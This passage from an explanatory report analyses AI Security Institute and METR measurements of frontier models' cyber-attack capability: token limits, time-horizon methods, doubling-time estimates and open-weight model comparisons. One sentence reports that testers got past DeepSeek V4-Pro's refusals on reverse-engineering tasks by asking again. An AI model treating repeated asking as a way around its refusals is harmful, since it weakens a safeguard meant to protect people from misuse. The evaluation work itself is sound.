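The largest change is probably the token limit, which rose from 2.5 million to 50 million for the two higher levels. That 20-fold increase is about 4.3 doublings. At the rate in the institute's own example, a little over 5 percentage points per doubling, it would add roughly 23 points. The effect on these tasks could be larger or smaller, because it varies with the model and the difficulty of the task. If the estimate is about right, the best models would have scored near 50% under the old limit, still far above the occasional successes of 2025.

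The drop from ten attempts per task to five affects claims about first successes, though it doesn't bias averages. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, but only a 41% chance in five. A weak model tested in 2025 was therefore more likely to solve a task at least once than it would have been under the 2026 arrangements.

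The tasks differ too. In July 2026, the institute's full suite had 96 tasks, and it used 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Only eight of those 70 were expert-level. If the full suite had 21 expert-level tasks, as the spring scores suggest, the other 13 were not used in those comparisons. Most of the expert-level tasks behind the 71.4% would then have no comparable record from earlier models, and the 13 tasks could be harder or easier than the original eight.

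Rerunning the model from April 2025 on the current tasks with 50 million tokens would give the cleanest comparison. Without that rerun, the evidence supports a large rise at expert level but not an exact number of points.

### Open-weight models in July 2026

In July, the institute used its difficulty levels again in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, while a company keeps control of a closed model such as Mythos Preview. The institute gave each model five attempts at the 70 comparison tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

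GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025 AISI had found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months. Neither open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether future open-weight models would repeat those two models' gains.

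The match is least certain at expert level, where the comparison rested on only eight tasks, so each task counted for 12.5 percentage points. To check whether its choice of conditions had affected the pairings, the institute also compared the models using all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. So although a model's score depends heavily on the test conditions, its position relative to other models may depend on them much less.

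The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the researchers got past this by asking again a few times.

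Opus 4.6 was among the models with the top apprentice-level scores in April. By July, anyone could download a model of similar ability, and no company could monitor its use or withdraw it.

### Why the scores rose

The AI Security Institute attributes AI progress in general to better algorithms, more and better training data, and more computing power. It says agents have recently sped up progress, and that better reasoning and better scaffolds are probably reinforcing each other.

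Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. This should help with puzzles in which the first idea often fails. In the shopping-list example, a request for list 1 might return an error. A reasoning model can consider whether the site blocked the request or the address was wrong, and choose its next command accordingly, where another model might repeat the same request until it runs out of tokens.

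The timing fits this explanation. AISI dates the emergence of reasoning models to late 2024, the same quarter in which an average score on apprentice-level tasks first passed 20%. The best score then rose more than three times as fast over the next nine months as it had over the previous year. But developers were also changing their training data, their methods and how much computing power they used, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from reasoning.

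Better scaffolds probably explain less of the long-term rise. The institute gained nearly 10 points from two weeks of work on scaffolding, but it tracks progress with a simple scaffold that it tries to keep the same, so most of the improvement on its charts should come from the models. Part of that improvement may come from better agent skills, such as using a command line correctly and keeping to a plan. A model without the early o1's trouble with tools would score higher even if it knew no more about security.

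Better general coding skill is another plausible cause. An exploit is often a short program, and finding a flaw usually means reading someone else's code. Scores on the AI Security Institute's software engineering tests rose much as cyber scores did. The best models went from completing under 5% of software tasks that would take a person over an hour in late 2023 to 42% by mid-2025. Over nearly the same period, the best apprentice-level cyber score rose from under 9% to 50%. GPT-5.3-Codex, one of OpenAI's coding models, was one of the two most capable models on cyber tasks among those released in February 2026.

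After testing GPT-5.5, the institute suggested that cyber skill is emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder. The strongest evidence is that models from two rival companies reached nearly the same expert-level score within weeks of each other. If only Mythos Preview had improved so much, something particular to Anthropic's training would have been a more plausible explanation.

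The evidence does not rule out deliberate training in security, though. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have trained their models on large numbers of hacking puzzles, which would also explain why their scores rose together. Developers have a commercial motive to teach security skills, because companies want to find flaws in their own software. The institute's researchers reportedly receive no information about how companies train their top models, so this possibility is hard for them to check. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on security material would provide much stronger evidence than scores from finished products.

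The two causes can also operate together. General skill may account for most of the rise in cyber scores, while some practice on security tasks teaches a model which tools to use and which flaws to look for first. The by-product view requires only that cyber scores would keep rising without such practice, and the similar rise in software engineering makes that credible.

If work on coding and reasoning also improves a model's cyber skill, a developer cannot keep the model weak at hacking simply by leaving hacking out of its training. Digital Watch reports that the institute also concluded that further increases in cyber performance could follow quickly. In December 2026 the institute described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", although its evidence by then came from a simulated network rather than from tasks sorted by difficulty.

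## How task length is turned into a doubling time

Success rates eventually saturate, but testers can in principle keep adding longer tasks. The AI Security Institute therefore also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability. If the best models' 50% horizon rose from 10 to 20 minutes in a year, the doubling time would be one year.

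The method comes from METR, a non-profit research group. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, AI research and cybersecurity. Testers first estimate how long each task would take a human. They then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and use it to find the model's horizon, the task length at which it has a chosen success rate. Finally, they plot the horizons of the best models by release date and calculate how long the horizon takes to double. The institute followed the same steps with its own cyber tasks.

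### Giving each task a human time

For most of their tasks, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert takes 20 minutes and another takes 80, the geometric mean is √(20 × 80) = 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. According to METR (2026), ordinary averages would have made the human times about 25% longer.

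The AI Security Institute (AISI) based its December 2025 result on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take, which are weaker data than measured times. By May 2026, it had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite. It still used estimates for the rest, and acknowledged that these could be too high or too low.

Even careful timings depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own software projects and compared how long its maintainers and outside contractors needed to solve them. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. On the problems both groups tried, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

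An hour of human time in these tests therefore means an hour of work by a capable person who is new to the problem. This comparison probably suits hacking better than office work, because an intruder often starts with little knowledge of the target's systems.

Discarding failed attempts may also make the recorded times for long tasks too short. Often fewer than half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, and the people who finished were probably faster than those who gave up would have been. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human participants, it gave a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers thought this figure was artificially low because their payment scheme had encouraged people to guess or give up early.

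The choice of human times can greatly change a cyber horizon. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and reports that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes in June 2025. The institute's figure for about the same date was over an hour. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times.

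The estimates were also tied to competition records, which give the fastest team's time, usually much shorter than a typical expert's. If a puzzle that takes most experts an hour is recorded as a ten-minute task, a model that solves it gets credit for only ten minutes. In the discussion under *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were much shorter than those METR had found for software.

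AISI accepts that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed, but it still uses human times because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. One alternative is to infer a task's difficulty from the models' own results. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this, then converts the difficulty into an estimated human time so that researchers don't need to time people on every new set of tasks. The conversion still requires some real human times, so errors in those times would carry over into the estimates.

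### Fitting the success curve

Once each task has a length, the testers compare the lengths with a model's successes and failures. For a task of length *L*, the curve gives the probability of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *L*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. A computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that best fit the results. Kwa and colleagues also gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a model could not raise its horizon much by knowing one trick.

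Because the curve uses logarithms of time, doubling a task's length always reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from one hour to two. The table shows the curve for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour and *b* = 0.6, which is close to the slope that METR's results imply.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
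| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for models as they get longer for people. This is broadly true of METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that the time people needed accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But those tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and it is harder to predict which of two tasks a model will do better on when they are similar in length.

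Some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and others are slow for people but easy for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of the first kind. The institute has seen similar mismatches in its cyber tasks and calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance".

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more specific weakness when they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models using a curve that could bend where the data required it. Longer tasks were harder for the models overall, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could manage three-minute tasks needed little improvement to manage 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also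 predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version.

This is a concern for the institute's December result because the horizon started at under ten minutes. A rise from 6 minutes to 60 is about 3.3 doublings, and 2.3 of them are below 30 minutes. If the institute's cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, most of the reported growth was in a range where human time is a weak guide to difficulty. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the cyber tasks may not have one.

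The trend could still be sound even if the task lengths are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. That method may therefore track general ability well even if some of the task lengths it gives are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

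### Reading off the 50% and 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%. At that point the odds of success are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and solving the formula for the length gives

*L*₈₀ = *h* × 2^(−ln 4 / *b*)

With *b* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about one-fifth of the 50% horizon, so the invented model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between one-sixth and one-quarter of their 50% horizons.

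AISI gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was also between four and six, the model's 50% horizon was between 64 and 96 minutes. This agrees with the December report's figure of over an hour by mid-2025.

The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent. If a model improves on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve can become shallower, which may lower the 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

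Higher reliability is harder to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, about three times as many as in the institute's entire narrow suite. Failing a single broken task may also make a model appear unable to reach 99% at any length.

### What a one-hour horizon means

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person an hour, not to how long the model works. When models succeed, they are usually much faster.

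A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour may consistently solve some one-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency throughout METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate might suggest.

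A model with a one-hour horizon can't do every task that takes a professional an hour, because the test tasks are self-contained, have a clear goal and can be marked automatically. Kwa and colleagues checked METR's longer tasks for 16 features of messier work, such as surroundings that change during the task or irreversible mistakes. For each additional feature a task had, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than expected from its length.

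Messiness did not appear to slow progress, though. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both tidier and messier tasks. This is reassuring about the trend, but none of METR's tasks had more than eight of the 16 messiness features, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

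Horizons also vary widely by type of task. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

In cybersecurity, the total amount of work can also be a misleading guide to task length. Checking 1,000 websites for the flaw in the shopping-list puzzle might take a person weeks, but METR would count this as a short task done 1,000 times, because many people or models could divide the sites between them. For METR, each step of a long task depends on the steps before it, as when debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault.

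AISI applies each time horizon only to tasks similar to those in its narrow suite, run under its standard test conditions, including the token limit.

### Fitting the doubling time

To measure the pace of progress, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the starting date, *t* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

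log₂ *H*(*t*) = log₂ *H*₀ + *t*/*D*

The slope of the line is 1/*D*, the number of doublings per month. If the line rises by one doubling every eight months, *D* is 8.

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the 50% horizon was under ten minutes in early 2023 and had passed one hour by the middle of 2025, with a doubling time of roughly eight months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in one year and by a factor of 8 in two years.

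AISI later added that its November estimate of the doubling time had been eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. The two doubling times should agree if the slope *b* stays about the same from one model to the next, because the 80% horizon is then a roughly fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

Fitting an exponential is a modelling choice, and METR's data supports it better than AISI's does. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted METR's data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Their horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly 12 doublings. AISI's December result covers only three or four doublings, so other curves could fit it almost as well. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and says it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

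### Checking the eight months by arithmetic

The institute dates the start and end of the rise only as "early 2023" and "mid-2025". If these mean March 2023 and June 2025, the rise lasted 27 months. The doubling time is 27 months divided by the number of doublings, log₂(task length at the end / task length at the start).

| Horizon in March 2023 | Horizon in June 2025 | Number of doublings | Doubling time |
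|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.6 | 10.4 months |
| 5.8 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.4 | 8 months |
| 8 minutes | 83 minutes | 3.4 | 8 months |
| 10 minutes | 104 minutes | 3.4 | 8 months |

A rise from exactly ten minutes to exactly one hour would give a doubling time of about 10.4 months, noticeably longer than the institute's figure. Even the shortest plausible period, from April 2023 to May 2025, gives 9.7 months, so different dates would not remove the difference.

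The round numbers give a slower pace than a doubling every eight months, probably because the institute describes the horizon as starting at "less than" one figure and ending at "over" another. A horizon that doubled every eight months could have started near six minutes and reached one hour, or started at eight minutes and reached 83. Both fit the institute's description, so the eight-month figure is consistent with the rest of the result.

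The fitted line takes account of every leading model and doesn't have to pass through the first and last points, so its doubling time can differ somewhat from one calculated from those two points alone.

### What "upper bound" means

The AI Security Institute gives an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time. A longer doubling time means slower progress, so the estimate is that progress was at least as fast as this bound implies.

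The true doubling time could be shorter, and one likely reason is that the institute plotted updated versions of some older models at their original release dates. The institute gives this caution about its charts in general.

Suppose a model had a horizon of 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023, and its developer later improved it to 6. If the institute tested only the improved version, its chart would show a rise from 6 minutes to 60 by June 2025, with a doubling time of 8.1 months. Testing the original version would have given a rise from 4 minutes to 60 and a doubling time of 6.9 months.

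The token limit, which restricts newer models more than older ones, probably has a similar effect. By February 2026 AISI had lowered its doubling-time estimate to 4.7 months, although that figure covers only progress since late 2024.

### How errors in task length affect the doubling time

If the institute's experts had underestimated the length of every task by half, all the horizons would be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change because the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. This is why METR has more confidence in its trend than in any one model's horizon. For example, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

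An error that differs between short and long tasks affects the doubling time, and Kwa and colleagues found such an error in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks. Its creators had asked people to estimate how long each repair would take. For tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues used a typical value of 3.9 minutes. When they timed contractors on four of these tasks, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took about as long as expected.

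Weaker models mostly solve short tasks, so underestimating how long those tasks take makes early horizons too short and progress look too fast. Horizons appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers thought the underestimated times probably caused at least some of the difference. But only six tasks were timed, and the estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which the contractors had not.

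The institute's December figure relied on the same kind of evidence, so it could contain the same kind of error. Experts may forget to count the time it takes to read instructions and get started, which matters most for short tasks. In recordings of people doing METR tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, these steps took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

Even a much smaller error than the one in SWE-bench Verified would change the doubling time. Suppose the institute's experts judged hour-long tasks correctly but estimated 6 minutes for tasks that actually take 12. The horizon would then have risen from 12 minutes to 60, instead of from 6 to 60, and the doubling time would be 11.6 months instead of 8.1.

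The eight-month doubling time is therefore an upper bound only if the experts' estimates were about equally accurate for short and long tasks. The later versions of older models and the token limit make progress look too slow, while underestimating how long the short tasks take makes it look too fast. Timing people on the short tasks would help show which effect is larger. The six longest tasks also need more timings, since AISI still had only a few in May 2026.

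## Why the doubling time was revised and where the tests ran out

In May 2026, AISI disclosed that in February it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than either estimate predicted, but the narrow task suite had no tasks long enough to measure by how much.

### Two estimates with different starting dates

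The eight-month estimate, from November 2025, covers progress since early 2023 at both 50% and 80% reliability. The 4.7-month estimate covers only the 80% horizon since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. Over two years it grows 34-fold or 8-fold, a large difference for a government planning that far ahead.

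Some of the drop probably comes from the later starting date. A single trend line averages the growth rates over the period it covers. Suppose the horizon doubled every ten months from March 2023 to December 2024, then every 4.7 months until June 2025. It would double 2.1 times in the first 21 months and 1.3 times in the next six. That makes 3.4 doublings in 27 months, or one every eight months on average, so both estimates could describe the same history.

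AISI calls the February figure an acceleration from the November one. To show how much of the change came from newly released models, it would have to recalculate the November estimate from late 2024 onwards, using only the models it had at the time. It has not published that calculation.

Starting the trend in late 2024 makes technical sense because companies then began training their leading models in a new way. But choosing a start date after seeing the line turn upwards tends to produce a steep slope, and a shorter period contains fewer models. The later start is still better for judging the pace in 2026 because it leaves out models built before the change.

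### How the institute checked the 4.7 months

AISI had only a few leading models to fit, so one unusual model could have distorted the result. It tested this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well short of eight months. A doubling time in that range means growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year.

However, the range understates the uncertainty. All these fits used the same tasks, human times and starting date, so an error in any of those would shift all the results together.

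The institute also resampled the tasks and attempts 1,000 times for each model's horizon. Each time, it drew tasks at random from the existing ones, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. It drew from the model's attempts at each task in the same way, then fitted the success curve again. If the 1,000 horizons are close together, the result depends little on which tasks were in the suite or on luck in the attempts.

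Resampling tasks and attempts doesn't test whether the human times are accurate, and most of them were still estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined this problem in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

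If the same holds for the institute's tasks, the 4.7-month doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people did the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so progress would look slower than it is.

Another problem is the range of task lengths over which the horizon grew. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If that model was on the trend line, the trend horizon was just under three minutes a year earlier and about 30 minutes in early February 2026. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises in METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, which is almost exactly the same range.

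If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, the 4.7-month doubling time overstates the gain in skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appear to have made the harder step, from 30-minute tasks to tasks of several hours, within a few months.

### The models that broke the trend

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the 80% horizon would reach about 40 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months, or about 28 minutes if it doubled every eight months. But AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt within the usual token limit.

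The success curve from the previous section shows how unexpected this was. With the same slope (*b* = 0.6), a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would solve an eight-hour task about 32% of the time. Its chance of solving six such tasks with one attempt at each would be about 1 in 1,000. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview, solving five of the six every time.

The 80% horizon would not have reached eight hours until about August 2027 on the 4.7-month trend, or until early 2029 on the eight-month trend.

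Six tasks are a small sample, though, and AISI acknowledges that a larger set of long tasks might include ones that models find harder or easier. For instance, a task can take an expert all day because it involves a lot of unfamiliar code, which a model can read in minutes. If several of the six were like that, success on them would overstate how well the models handle long tasks in general.

The institute also pointed out that a model can improve notably without a new release, as Mythos Preview did after April. A trend line that plots each model at a single release date can't show this progress.

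### Why the suite could no longer fix a horizon

To find a model's horizon, testers need shorter tasks that it usually solves and longer ones that it often fails. The longest task in the institute's suite would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview had no failures among the longest tasks, so its horizon, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 80%, could be much longer.

The table shows how little one can infer about that point from a perfect score. It uses the same slope as before and assumes six independent tasks of ten hours each, with one attempt per task.

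| True 80% horizon | Chance of solving one ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 69% | 11% |
| 10 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 20 hours | 88% | 46% |
| 40 hours | 93% | 65% |
| 100 hours | 97% | 82% |

A perfect score makes a very short horizon unlikely but is compatible with one of 10 or 100 hours. AISI did make repeated attempts, which would strengthen the evidence against shorter horizons but would not set an upper limit. The slope is also uncertain. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

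For GPT-5.5, the upper limit depended heavily on the one long task that it did not always solve. About a third of resamples leave that task out, which gives GPT-5.5 a perfect record on the longest tasks and can make the fitted horizon extremely long. AISI's chart therefore shows very large upper error bars for both models.

METR reached a similar limit with its own suite, which had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, about three times as many long tasks as the institute had. Even so, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, whereas for earlier models it was usually about four times the bottom.

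On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they take a lot of expert time to prepare. Timing a 40-hour task takes an expert a full working week, and the testers need several experts and many such tasks. The institute said in May that it was building harder tests, mainly new simulated networks and ones with active defences.

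### What the token cap does to a horizon

AISI found that success rates without the limit of 2.5 million tokens are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate". GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier failures came from running out of tokens.

The 80% horizon can't be estimated reliably when a model solves nearly every task, because the method relies on success falling as tasks get longer. The model's few failures may be on short tasks as often as on long ones. If so, the slope *b* is close to zero. The formula for the horizon divides by *b*, so a tiny change in the results can move the estimate from hours to years. If the model never fails, there is no finite estimate.

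The token cap can greatly shorten an older model's horizon too. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit AI safety group, measured this with a different set of hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. That is nearly 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus measured for recent models.

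A time horizon therefore means little unless it is reported with its token budget. The institute could have lowered its token cap until the new models began to fail again, but that would have measured how efficiently the models use tokens more than how difficult a task they can do.

### Estimates from outside the institute

Lyptus published its study in 2026, too early to include Mythos Preview. It applied METR's method to 291 tasks and used the work of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder, the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. As with the institute's estimates, the doubling time is shorter when the starting date is later.

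Sean Peters, the founder of Lyptus, had estimated the doubling time at about five months in the rougher 2025 study described in the previous section. All of that study's longer tasks came from hacking competitions, which Peters later acknowledged was a weakness.

METR's estimates are mainly for software tasks. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% reliability for leading models from o1-preview onwards, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put METR's own figure at about 3.6 months at 50% reliability (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). By then METR had new, harder tasks, on which the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

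| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | Cyber | Previous five years | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
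| METR data, calculated by AISI, May 2026 | Mostly software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | Up to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Lyptus and the institute also roughly agree on the horizons. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's likely 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes, a doubling every 4.7 months gives two to three hours by early February 2026. Lyptus measured 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, both released that month, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. The token budgets were similar, at 2 million and 2.5 million.

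Peters's six-minute horizon for June 2025 does not fit this pattern. Going from there to 3.2 hours would take five doublings in eight months, a far faster rate than any in the table. Most of that increase must come from changes in the tasks, the human times and the test conditions.

### How far the estimates are independent

The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three groups use the same method. Peters, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, describes the Lyptus study as an extension of METR's work to hacking. If the method exaggerates progress on short tasks, for example, all the estimated doubling times could be too short.

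The groups also test many of the same models, so an unusually strong release from OpenAI or Anthropic raises all their trend lines at about the same time. Their tests overlap in subject matter too, since METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, and both Lyptus and the institute have used public hacking puzzles.

The human times are more independent. Each group timed different people: Lyptus used ten experts, METR hired contractors, and the institute used a separate group of experts. The other two groups also don't have access to the institute's private tasks. An error in one group's timings or software is therefore unlikely to explain why all three found fast growth in recent models. Their agreement supports a doubling time of roughly four to six months on self-contained tasks before Mythos Preview, but it can't show that the same pace applies to other kinds of work.

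### A one-off jump or a faster trend

AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of "a new, faster trend". An isolated break would shift the trend line up once without changing its slope, while a faster trend would make the slope steeper for later generations of models too.

The two possibilities soon lead to very different horizons. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was eight hours in April 2026 and the horizon then doubled every 4.7 months, the best models would reach about 22 hours by November. But going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours in just over six months would mean a doubling every 1.3 months. At that pace, the horizon would pass 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, by November.

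The software results make the second scenario very unlikely. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and a 50% horizon is normally several times longer than the 80% one. Software and hacking are different fields, but the skills are closely related, so a gap that large between them would be surprising.

A smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.2 months the institute calculated from METR's earlier data, but the pace may already have been that fast before Mythos Preview. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that recent models' horizons were growing tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. By this comparison, software progress was fast throughout 2026 and did not speed up much after April.

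Even the 3.6-month doubling time depends on which results are included in the fit. Kinniment and colleagues give a time horizon of about an hour for March 2025. Growth from one hour to 27 hours by November 2026 is a doubling every 4.2 months.

The LessWrong post also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could do this while it was a small share of their total computing power, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The author expected this limit to slow progress in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

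Some evidence from Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview, supports a lasting acceleration. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If so, the faster pace could continue, since each better model would help to build the next.

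That assessment concerns general ability at one company, though, and outsiders can't examine much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR said many of the redacted findings had several plausible interpretations.

In cybersecurity, the best models were already ahead of the trend before April. According to 4o4-ai, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both lines that Lyptus fitted. The AI Security Institute's December result on its hardest simulated network shows that progress continued after the spring, but it doesn't give a task length in human time, so it can't be converted into a doubling time. The institute didn't estimate a new time horizon in its July study of open-weight models either.

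A return to the eight-month pace therefore looks unlikely, and 4.7 months is a reasonable cautious estimate for self-contained cyber tasks. A somewhat shorter doubling time is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from software tasks. To settle the question for hacking, the institute would need cyber tasks much longer than 12 hours and at least a few generations of models that still fail some of them.

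## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

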